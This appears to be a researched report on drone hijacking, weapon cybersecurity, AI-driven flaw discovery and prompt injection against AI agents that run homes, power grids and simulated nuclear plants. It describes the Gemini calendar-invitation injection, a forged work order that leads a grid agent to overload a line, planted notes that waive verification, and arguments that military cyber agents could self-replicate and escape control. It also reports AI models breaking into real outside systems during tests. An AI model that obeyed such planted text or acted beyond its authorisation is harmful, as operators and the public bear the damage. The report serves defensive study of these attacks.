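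**Deliberate steering.** Ukraine makes the strongest accusation. Three days after the depot strike, its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had deliberately diverted them with electronic warfare. A ministry spokesman later told Reuters Ukraine had intelligence to prove it. Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic, but Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia when its own drones hit an ally. An adviser to Lithuania's president said only that deliberate redirection was possible.

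*Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, accepts that Russian interference causes most of the incidents but considers claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and navigation errors more plausible. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flies drones close to the border because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. If the source is right, a small error would be enough to carry a drone across the border.

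Russia denies interfering with GPS. Its foreign ministry asked for "at least some evidence", as Antonov (2026) reports in *Russia says Europe should show proof of claims about jamming GPS signals*. On the day of the depot strike, its defence ministry accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Latvia and Ukraine reject the accusation.

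The incidents continued after May. In August an Italian fighter shot down a drone over Latvia after it entered from Belarus. Lrytas' *Latvija* (2026) reports that the Latvian military identified the drone as Ukrainian and thought Russian electronic warfare very likely contributed. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into the three countries overnight on 11 November, and that one alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people.

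In early December the Estonian defence minister, Martin Herem, gave the fullest count so far. Ukrainian drones had entered Estonia's airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen on its territory. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that Herem's possible causes included route-setting mistakes and technical faults as well as Russian jamming or gunfire. Most of the drones stayed for only minutes. Ukraine had sent thousands against targets near Estonia, so even if that means only 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed into Estonian airspace.

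That pattern looks more like a side effect of heavy interference near a border than a reliable method of steering drones, although Russia could still have steered a few. A small error is enough to cause a brief crossing, but a drone that flies 40 km into Latvia and hits an oil depot is harder to explain.

### When a malfunction looks like a hijacking

In October Estonian prosecutors closed their investigation into the drone explosion at the Auvere chimney because the explosion had left too little of the drone to establish where it came from. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that the prosecutors also found no grounds to suspect an attack on Estonia. Herem nevertheless included it in the December count of Ukrainian drones.

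In June 2025, a US Navy drone boat appeared to go out of control while towboats were pulling a line of the drones out of a Californian harbour. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy software was off, but one suddenly lurched forward. It swerved back and forth on its tow rope until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water, then turned and sped towards the capsized boat. Another crew put their own boat in the way, and a third crew pulled the captain out.

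Investigators found that an operator on the dock had sent the boat a command by mistake, which released the lock that kept the software off. A spectator could easily have taken the incident for a hijacking. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, adds that the software was set to keep the boat 80 metres away from all other objects, which was impossible while it was tied to a towboat. This explains why the boat tried to get away, but not why it later turned back.

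Weeks later, another Navy drone boat stalled during a test, and a second one rammed it and vaulted over its deck. A source with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software, according to Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Navy declined to comment.

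The June boat responded to a remote command that its crew had not intended. An intruder sending the same command would have caused the same lurch, so the boat's movements could not show who was responsible. Suppose attacks cause 5% of such incidents. If an attack and a mistake look identical from outside, watching the boat leaves the estimated chance of an attack at 5%. If the command log contains an unrecognised sender, and such an entry is 20 times as likely after an attack as after a mistake, the estimate rises to about 51%. The Navy could check its records and question the operator, but an outside observer has only the video. The owner of a drone that crashes in enemy territory may not even have video.

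### Was the AI model ever the way in?

Among the Baltic incidents, the strike on the Rēzekne depot is the closest candidate for an AI targeting error. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian military's centre for unmanned systems, told the public broadcaster LSM that long-range drones carry "early forms of artificial intelligence" and search for targets programmed into them. He said the drones might have mistaken the depot's tanks for similar ones in Russia. According to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026), he based this on both drones having hit the same point.

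If Just Security is right that only one drone hit the depot, that argument fails. The idea still has some support, because oil tanks cover a tiny part of eastern Latvia and a drone built to attack oil terminals hit some. But precise spoofing or chance could also explain the hit. Latvian officials say they have no direct confirmation.

Even if Kairišs is right, nobody attacked the model. Just Security describes a possible sequence in which jamming of satellite navigation pushes a drone off course, the drone falls back on its recognition software, and the software picks out the wrong oil terminal. The model would have made this mistake in a place where its designers never meant it to be used. An attacker could exploit this by feeding the drone a false position to control which scene the model processes. To confirm any of this, investigators would need a readable computer from the wreckage,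 like the one recovered in Zaporizhzhia.

People are also less likely to notice an attack on a model than spoofing. A powerful spoofing transmitter affects every unprotected receiver within reach, including those used by airline pilots and bus companies, while a painted pattern or a backdoor affects only the weapons that run the vulnerable model. Near the Baltic, investigators can also readily explain any stray drone as a result of spoofing, so they may see no reason to test its recognition model, even if enough of the drone survives.

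An army with a pattern that works has reason to keep it secret, and a victim who discovers such an attack also has reason to fix the flaw quietly. The Americans found the first recordings of Predator video on a militant's laptop in 2008, about a year before the public heard of them, even though anyone with a $26 program could exploit the weakness involved.

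## How easily are weapon systems broken into, and what has AI changed?

In one Pentagon test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes the case. It draws on reports of Pentagon tests between 2012 and 2017, in which nearly every major weapon had a flaw serious enough to endanger its mission. The weapons were still in development, and the audit covered ordinary software rather than AI. But an AI-controlled drone also depends on ordinary software, a ground station and a radio link, so the same kinds of break-in could defeat it however good its AI is.

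### What testers needed to break in

Testers usually needed only simple methods to break in. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software with unchanged default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet. Another system gave users different rights but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. In some cases, just scanning a system shut down parts of it, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons.

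Once inside, testers could often extend their access until they controlled part or all of the system. One team took over the operators' terminals and watched their screens live. Another displayed a message telling the operators to insert two quarters to continue.

Operators often failed to notice when test teams broke in. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made its activity obvious on purpose. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In another case, an intrusion detector correctly picked up the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always showing red.

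Developers also left known flaws unfixed. In one system, they had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the new testers used the remaining flaws to take control. Officials blamed a contractor's error.

Many officials in charge of these weapons told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity test. Others called the test results unrealistic because the testers had received design information and access that an enemy would not have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA) replied that this help makes up for limits that testers face and an enemy doesn't, especially on time. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while a determined enemy could spend months or years on it. This reply is convincing if the enemy is a state with good spies or a captured machine, but less so if it is a militia with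 neither. One of the weapons kept out remote attackers, but not people with physical access to it.

GAO's audit could overstate how vulnerable the weapons are, because developers had a chance to fix the flaws before the weapons reached troops, and each of the more memorable examples comes from a single weapon. It could also understate the problem, because testers looked for the easiest way in rather than every flaw, and they generally did not examine industrial control systems or counterfeit parts. In one case they could not attack the contractor's network, although the weapon used it. GAO named no weapons, so outsiders cannot tell which of the flaws remain.

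### Newer results

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), decides whether a weapon is "survivable", meaning it can keep working under attack. Of the 12 systems judged in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), six were survivable, four were not and two were only partly so, mainly because of vulnerability to cyberattack.

Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems (30%) had passed. The new figure of 50% may reflect real progress, but it comes from only 12 systems. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of the 12 would pass about one time in eight.

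DOT&E also found that Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them during exercises. It considers this an improvement and credits specialist defenders who had joined the crews and handed out prepared responses. But in nine tests of physical security, teams found weaknesses at several military sites that would have let an intruder reach the computers inside.

Some of the limits that GAO described in 2018 remain. Some networks and subsystems are still off-limits to testers, and DOT&E says the Pentagon needs more trained people for its cyber red teams. Many results are also classified, including DOT&E's assessment of how well the MQ-4C Triton, a large naval reconnaissance drone, withstands cyberattack.

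Official testing of AI is at an earlier stage. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E's cyber assessment team hosted three working groups on methods and tools for testing AI, but only one of its 17 special assessments covered AI technology. DARPA's SABER programme is developing some of the attack methods that such tests will need.

### Fewer people to check the tests

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. He said the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he said of the wider policy, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

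The argument for fielding weapons early has some merit. Soldiers who wait years for a weapon face risks that test reports don't record, and jamming methods can change before a long test programme ends. But fielding a weapon early doesn't remove a flaw that a test would have found, and an enemy may find it instead.

The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show the size of the change and a partial recovery.

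| | Before the order | June 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 (January 2026) |
| Posts in the cyber assessment team | 10 | 5 | 9 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | – | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

GAO's table shows that 173 weapons were left on the oversight list after the office's removals. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* instead gives 173 as the number on the list in May 2025, before the office removed 90.

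The staff cuts do not explain all 92 of the programmes that DOT&E no longer oversees. DOT&E had finished testing some, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed its oversight. Even with fewer programmes, the number per authorised post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8.

In July 2025, for example, DOT&E stopped overseeing operational tests of the Over-the-Horizon Weapon System, a Navy missile system that ships use against other ships. The Navy will finish those tests itself, but the independent office will no longer assess how well the system withstands cyberattack.

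The officers who oversee individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A halt to a support contract also cut their access to test data for about two months. Military Times points out that GAO found a higher risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a hidden defect.

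Officers reported a loss of expertise in electronic warfare. This may be the most worrying gap for drones, because jamming and spoofing are the attacks they face most often. The cyber assessment team, by contrast, is nearly back to its old size.

A growing number of weapons may also bypass the office's oversight. As of February 2026, it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, a fast track for new equipment. Its officers fear that the armed services could use that route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

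GAO made 13 recommendations for weapons testing in December 2025, including earlier involvement of testers. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to a letter from members of Congress released by Senator Warren's office (2026). The members also wrote that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. They strongly oppose the cuts, but that claim is easy to check. Without the reports, outsiders would have to rely on occasional audits to track whether weapons are getting safer.

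### How AI speeds up the search for flaws

The break-ins of 2012 to 2017 needed no AI, but they did need skilled people with time to look for flaws. Such people were scarce, and AI greatly reduces how much of their time is needed. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can read part of a program, guess where it might fail and write an input to test the guess. It then runs the test and uses the result to make a better guess. One person can run many agents at once. The agents need something to examine, such as a connection to the system or a copy of the software, which an attacker can take from a captured drone if its storage is unencrypted.

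AI also makes minor flaws more dangerous. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in a September 2026 speech that defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but AI can now chain seemingly insignificant ones together to do real damage (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026).

The weapon with unencrypted internal messages is a simple example of a chain. An ordinary user's account gives little power, and readable messages are harmless if no outsider can see them, but together they let an ordinary user get an administrator's password.

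Longer chains of flaws are harder for people to find because there are so many combinations. A system with 20 minor flaws has 6,840 ways to use three of them in sequence (20 × 19 × 18), and all of them remain if a defender repairs only the critical flaws. Nearly all of these sequences are useless to an attacker. A human team would try only the few that looked promising, but software can try far more.

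Stanton also said that the number of zero-days had risen tenfold, though the report of the speech gives no starting date or count. The figure can only include zero-days that somebody has found, so it is evidence that searches are finding more flaws, not that software has become ten times worse. Many of the flaws may have been there for years.

The increase still matters because people have to repair the flaws that the search finds. Suppose a maintenance team can fix 100 flaws a month. It keeps up if 80 new ones arrive each month, but if 800 arrive, its backlog grows by 700 a month. Stanton said the Pentagon had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, so it probably had a backlog before the increase began.

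In the best-known claim about AI and secret US computers, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Anthropic tightly limits access to Mythos.

*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites an unnamed US official who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together. The official said that Mythos had found certain flaws in highly secure systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

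The official's version is safer to rely on, since Warner was repeating someone else's account. A tester who has found a flaw still has to reach it, write an exploit that works reliably and avoid detection. Neither statement, as reported, mentions weapons. But even the cautious version means a model quickly found weaknesses in systems the government guards closely.

Other models may be able to do similar work. In a letter reported by the Associated Press, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories had a reason to play down the danger, because they wanted the government to lift a ban on foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's newest models. But many of them said they regularly used other models for security work, including open-source ones. If they are right, restricting one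 company's model will not keep this ability from an enemy for long.

**Cheaper exploits would make smaller fleets worth attacking.** In the earlier example, an exploit cost $2 million and each drone $20,000, so an attack paid off only against more than 100 drones. If AI cut the cost of the exploit to $200,000, the break-even point would fall to 10 drones. Mixing designs would also protect a fleet less. Breaking all four designs in a $20 million fleet would cost $800,000 instead of $8 million, raising the return from 2.5 to 25 times the outlay. The tenfold fall in cost is an assumption, and AI does not remove other expenses, such as getting a transmitter close enough to the drones.

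### Who gains, the attacker or the defender?

Defenders can use the same AI models, so faster discovery of vulnerabilities doesn't automatically favour the attacker. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a Georgetown University study, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI might affect each. Lohn found that AI would strengthen some of the advantages on each side, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

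Lohn lists advantages for both attackers and defenders. Attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike, when and for what purpose, while defenders have to keep their systems running reliably and deal with more bureaucracy. But defenders decide how their networks are built and can watch what happens inside them. Attacks also take time, and an attacker has to get through every layer of defence.

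Some of these arguments seem to conflict because they apply to different stages of an attack. An attacker needs only one way into a fleet's ground station, and AI agents can try many. After that, the attacker may still have to pass several barriers before reaching the drones, and each gives the defender another chance to notice the intrusion. In GAO's test reports, defenders often lacked this advantage because the testers moved freely once inside and nobody read the logs. AI could help defenders by reading every log.

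Much depends on how fast each side finds a flaw and how long a repair takes. Suppose that attackers and defenders search independently and at steady rates. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw before the defender has repaired it is then

1 − [d ÷ (a + d)] × e^(−a × t)

where a and d are the rates at which the attacker and the defender find the flaw, and t is the time between the defender's discovery and the repair of every weapon. The figures below are illustrative.

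| Situation | Attacker finds the flaw after, on average | Defender finds it after, on average | Repair takes | Attacker gets there before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 months | 20 months | 2 months | 55% |
| AI speeds up both searches | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 82% |
| Repairs speed up as well | 2 months | 2 months | 6 days | 55% |
| Defender searches five times as fast as attacker | 2 months | 12 days | 2 months | 69% |
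| Defender searches faster and repairs faster | 2 months | 12 days | 6 days | 25% |

If AI speeds up the attacker's and the defender's searches for flaws equally but repairs still take two months, the attacker gains, because that is now plenty of time to find the same flaw. Unless repairs also get faster, the defender is worse off than before AI, even when searching five times as fast as the attacker.

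Weapons are slow to repair because engineers usually have to test a fix before they trust it in an aircraft or a missile, though the developers who fixed one flaw out of 20 were slow even allowing for that. Cheap drones with remote updates may be quicker to fix, but attackers could also target the update channel. Defenders have their best chance to find flaws before delivery, when the developers have the full source code and the enemy may have nothing to examine. A Pentagon-funded project called CADAVER, which finished in the 2025 fiscal year, was meant to use AI to find flaws in complex military software in this way. Mathematically verifying software could rule out some kinds of flaw altogether.

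Defenders could also let AI agents make the repairs, but Stanton will not allow this on military networks unless the operators understand what the agent is doing. An infantryman under fire may be relying on a radio connected to the network, and an agent that changed a setting could cut that soldier off. An enemy might try to turn such an agent against its owner. Attackers can usually accept more mistakes, since a failed attempt on someone else's network may do them little harm.

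Lohn adds a reason to doubt that attackers gain as much from cyberattacks as people once thought. Cyber operations played a somewhat limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where the Russians preferred conventional weapons. Cyberattacks may also play a limited role against drones at the front, since an army that can jam a drone today has little reason to spend months breaking into its software. It will have more reason to do so if drones stop depending on radio links and exploits become cheaper.

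Lohn's study dates from April 2025, before the tests of Mythos, and Lohn describes its assessments as preliminary. The newer evidence shows that flaws can already be found rapidly, and plans should account for this. It provides much less information about how quickly defenders can repair them.

### AI agents that attack on their own

Besides finding flaws to exploit, an AI agent could carry out the whole attack. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that armed forces will build such agents and could lose control of them, with catastrophic results.

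Dubber and Lazar started from a standard description of a cyberattack in seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares a malicious program, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs lasting access, sets up a channel for commands and finally does the intended damage. They cited AI tools that could already handle each of the first six stages with little or no human help. They thought AI was weakest at the last stage, because it requires an agent to pursue a goal through a messy real network. In their view, the remaining work was mostly joining the parts together.

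They then compare such an agent with a physical weapon. A drone that escapes its owner's control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software needs neither and can copy itself to computers in many countries, so no one could stop it by cutting one cable or seizing one machine. The agent would also be built for harm, since states would want it to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections.

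One objection to AI attack agents is that they will be too fragile. AI models still fail in unfamiliar situations, and an enemy would deliberately create some. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because data travels in fixed formats. They add that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 did more than $14 billion of damage although neither could adapt to what it encountered. This shows that an attack program can be destructive without adapting, but it is weaker evidence that a complicated agent could keep working for months without help.

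Copying a large AI model creates a lot of network traffic, which could expose an agent that spreads by copying itself. Dubber and Lazar argue that the traffic might still go unnoticed, since companies have failed to notice past thefts of hundreds of gigabytes in time. They suggest that an agent could put full copies only on powerful, neglected computers and tiny programs everywhere else. They concede that a model split between distant machines would run slowly, which makes this the most speculative part of their case.

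**Governments could ban them.** Dubber and Lazar think a ban would fail because cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny. Inspection is also difficult, since revealing an exploit to an inspector destroys its value. Stolen code also spreads, as the leak of the NSA's hacking tools showed. These are good reasons to doubt that a ban would be enough, but a treaty could still discourage states that worry about losing control of their own agents.

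Parts of Dubber and Lazar's argument have become more plausible. Several AI companies have disclosed that their models broke into the systems of real outside organisations during tests in 2026, according to DefenseScoop. When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent of this kind.

The US Army now wants AI agents that can find their way through computer systems by themselves and are capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about the programme, called ECHOTRIBBLE, that Army Cyber Command sent to possible contractors. The programme is at an early stage, so the documents are evidence only of what the Army wants.

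David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a halt to AI development, told Biddle that such a mandate was "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have already attacked targets that nobody meant them to attack. The Army could reduce that danger by limiting which networks an agent may enter and requiring a person to approve each attack, though this would slow its attacks. But even a careful operator will know less about an enemy's network than about the Army's own. If an agent mistakes a hospital's computers for a military target, the people who launched it may not find out until after others do.

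## Can AI agents that run power, water and military networks be turned against their owners?

Researchers have turned AI agents against their owners in homes and in simulated plants, but there appears to be no public case involving a working power station, waterworks or military network. An agent running one of these would have a login that lets it control equipment. An outsider who can influence what the agent reads may be able to use that login through the agent, without stealing it.

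### How an agent comes to control equipment

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Most of it follows fixed rules, such as opening a drain when a tank reaches a certain level. Engineers want AI agents to handle situations the rules don't cover.

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) describes an agent for a water treatment plant. Forecasting software predicts how high the water in the tanks will rise and how long the plant has before something fails. A language model receives these forecasts, recent trends and passages from the plant's manual, then chooses how much water to drain and for how long. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), several agents work to correct a fault. One proposes new settings, another tests them in a simulator, and a third checks whether they are safe before they reach the plant.

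A language model can only control equipment by calling tools, which are small programs that each carry out one kind of action, such as setting a pump's speed. The tool runs with the agent's permissions. The plant's control software can check that the login is valid and the value is within range, but not whether the operator or a stranger prompted the action.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an outsider can trick it into using authority that the outsider lacks. The outsider's instructions might arrive in a maintenance ticket, a supplier's manual, a message or even a security log, which may record whatever username an intruder typed. The agent reads them together with its orders, and may follow them for the reasons described earlier for robots.

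### Opening windows with a calendar invitation

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that Google's Gemini assistants could be turned against their users, testing this on their own accounts and homes. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and an ordinary laptop.

The researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which a calendar agent fetched when the user asked about upcoming events. Google had tried to contain this kind of attack by keeping each agent's working material private and letting only a central model start other agents. But the calendar agent included the title in its answer to the central model, which followed the hidden instructions. It waited until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then started the home agent, which opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights.

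The calendar agent could not control the windows. The attack worked because the central model could both read the calendar and use the home agent.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks in all, including some that deleted appointments or streamed video of the victim. The demonstrations show that these attacks can work, but don't measure how often they succeed. The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and filters for planted instructions. They estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to medium or lower.

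The attacker also had limited control after sending the invitation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that in the video-streaming attack, the planted text took effect only if the user asked about the calendar, and the attacker had no way to send further commands. These limits would seriously hinder an attack on a power plant, where the most harmful action depends on what the plant is doing at that moment.

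### A base's power controller

A hypothetical military base uses 10 megawatts at midday. Two supply lines carry 5 megawatts each, and each is rated for 8. An AI agent reads the meters, weather forecasts and contractors' work orders, and it can open breakers and start generators.

Suppose an AI agent controls the two power lines that supply a military base. An attacker who has taken over a contractor's account files a work order to disconnect one line at noon for a repair. If the agent obeys, the other line has to carry the base's full load of 10 megawatts, 25% more than its rating. Protective equipment then disconnects that line too, and the base loses its outside power.

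| What happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| The false work order enters the ticket system | Staff confirm the job with the contractor by another route |
| The agent reads the order alongside its instructions | A separate model with no control tools reads outside text and passes on only set facts, such as a date and an equipment number |
| The agent decides to open the breaker | The agent may only draft a plan when a request comes from outside |
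| The agent calls the breaker tool with its own login | The tool waits for a duty engineer's approval |
| The control software receives a valid command | A separate program calculates the effect and blocks an overload |
| The remaining line overloads | Relays that the agent can't adjust protect the line, and backup generators start automatically |

Each safeguard has a different weakness. The engineer might approve the command because a genuine-looking work order supports it. The relays prevent a fire but not a blackout. The program that calculates the command's effect can find the overload without detecting the deception, because it only compares the load of 10 with the rating of 8, but it needs correct figures for both.

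### Checking the physical effect

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested this kind of program, which calculates the physical effects of commands, on a standard small model of a power grid. Rafy used software in place of a language model and set it to propose an unsafe action 84% of the time when under attack. It made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A check of the commands' format stopped none of them, and a filter for suspicious wording let 210 through. The program that calculated effects stopped all of them.

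That perfect score means little by itself, because the program checked actions against the same grid model that defined which ones were unsafe. Rafy therefore introduced errors into the model. When the actual loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, the program accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the lines could carry 20% less than recorded, it accepted 30%. On the base, a line recorded at 8 megawatts might be able to carry only 6.4, so the program would allow a load of 7 megawatts and the line would overload.

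An attacker can also falsify the figures. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a local grid with 26 solar installations whose operator had to decide whether they could safely export more power. Too much would push the voltage over the legal limit. The attacker controlled the data from the installations, which both the operator and the safety program relied on. The safety program approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests. Its tests for faulty data rarely helped, because there were few other sensor readings to check the false values against.

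Asking the same sensors again didn't help either, since the attacker could repeat the lie. What worked was to read up to four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter, and to require at each one that

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ legal limit

Suppose the voltage limit is 1.050, where 1 is the normal voltage, and a request would raise the voltage by 0.010. The true voltage is 1.045, but the attacker makes it look like 1.035. The original program calculates that the request would bring the voltage to 1.045 and approves it, while the meter check calculates 1.055 and rejects it.

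With a small trial step added to test the prediction, this method approved only 3.1% of unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of safe ones, but Xia deliberately chose requests close to the limit, so that rate would probably be lower in everyday use. When an attacker designed the false data specifically to defeat the method, it approved about 20% of unsafe requests.

Xia also let three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models make the decisions, with no safety program to stop them. They did better than the earlier experiments with robots might suggest. They usually chose to consult the independent meters, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data broke the voltage limit. A planted note saying that no verification was necessary led Haiku, the cheapest model to run, to approve two of 29 unsafe requests and Sonnet to approve one. Opus approved none. The separate safety program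 blocked all three approvals.

These results are encouraging, but the test used a single fixed note, and a determined attacker would try many wordings. The models were also cautious with honest requests, releasing only 68% to 76% of the power they could safely have released.

A safety program that blocks harmful actions won't help if the attacker wants the agent to do nothing useful. *SiLR* (2026) includes tests of "stall" attacks, in which planted text leads an agent to make tiny, permitted adjustments that never fix the fault. On the base, an agent might keep adjusting the batteries while the power runs out. A time limit after which a person takes over would help.

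### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) assigned five AI agents the roles of a nuclear control-room crew, including a senior operator and a safety adviser. All five ran on the same language model. An attacking program could send up to ten messages per session, using disguises such as an outside regulator, a manager or a supplier, and it received a short report after each message. An attack succeeded only if the simulated plant lost one of its six critical safety functions.

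The researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four fairly small models, and 8.7% to 12.1% of the sessions succeeded, depending on the model. Fifty sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. Requiring all four models to approve each action could therefore have stopped every recorded attack, though an attacker who knew about this requirement might find messages that worked on all of them.

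Replayed attacks probably understate the danger. In a larger experiment, the attacking program wrote new messages for two of the models and succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had been the most resistant of the four models in the replays. The selection of sessions also differed, so the new messages may not explain the whole increase.

Adding a safety adviser had mixed effects. With ten other safeguards already switched on and the plant running normally, the adviser lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Haiku. Haiku's adviser often approved requests from people who falsely claimed authority, so an adviser that runs on the same model as the crew can have the same weakness. In the other three settings, the adviser lowered Haiku's rate by 5 to 11 percentage points, but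 in one of them it raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 23.6% to 40.3%. Each rate comes from about 72 sessions, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

The simulation was simple and text-based, so the percentages don't apply to real reactors.

### Sabotage without AI agents

Attackers have damaged or switched off physical equipment for years without any agent to trick.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it. It could spread on USB sticks to computers with no internet connection, and it used four zero-days in Windows. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Its builders needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment.

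In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had broken into three electricity companies' networks months earlier through infected email attachments, then stolen logins for remote access. On the day, they opened breakers with the companies' own control software. Engineers restored power within hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. A year later, attackers cut off roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour, using malware that could itself send commands to grid equipment.

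The Norwegian case needed far less skill. On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a gate at a dam in Bremanger and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). That is about 7.2 million litres, or roughly three Olympic swimming pools. Nobody was hurt. The Record reports that the small dam served a fishery and was not part of the power grid. According to Norwegian press reports, the hackers got in because a control panel accessible from the internet had a weak password.

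On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and cold, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes a break-in that was mostly simple. Each farm had a remote-access device on the internet that did not require two-factor authentication, and many of the controllers connected to it still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto some controllers and deleted the files on others. They failed to damage one type of operator's computer where it had a different password, because they could not guess it.

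The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska says the attackers' access also put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. At the large heating plant, the attackers spent months in the network before security software blocked their data-destroying program.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers entered through a private mobile network, where a wrong setting let any device contact any other. They shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but the operators reacted quickly and customers kept their heating.

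The attackers' identity is still disputed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Polish investigators attributed the attack to a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

### What an agent would change

| Attack | What the attackers needed | With a broadly authorised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | A route into an isolated plant, zero-days and expert knowledge of its equipment | The agent could supply much of the knowledge, but text would still have to reach it |
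| Ukraine, 2015 | Stolen logins and months inside the networks | Planted text might open breakers without a stolen login |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Malware that could send commands to grid equipment | The agent's tools could already send them |
| Norway, 2025 | Apparently a weak password | Little would change, because entry was already easy |
| Poland, 2025 | Mostly factory passwords and poorly protected remote access | Entry would be no easier, but intruders might find it easier to stop generation |

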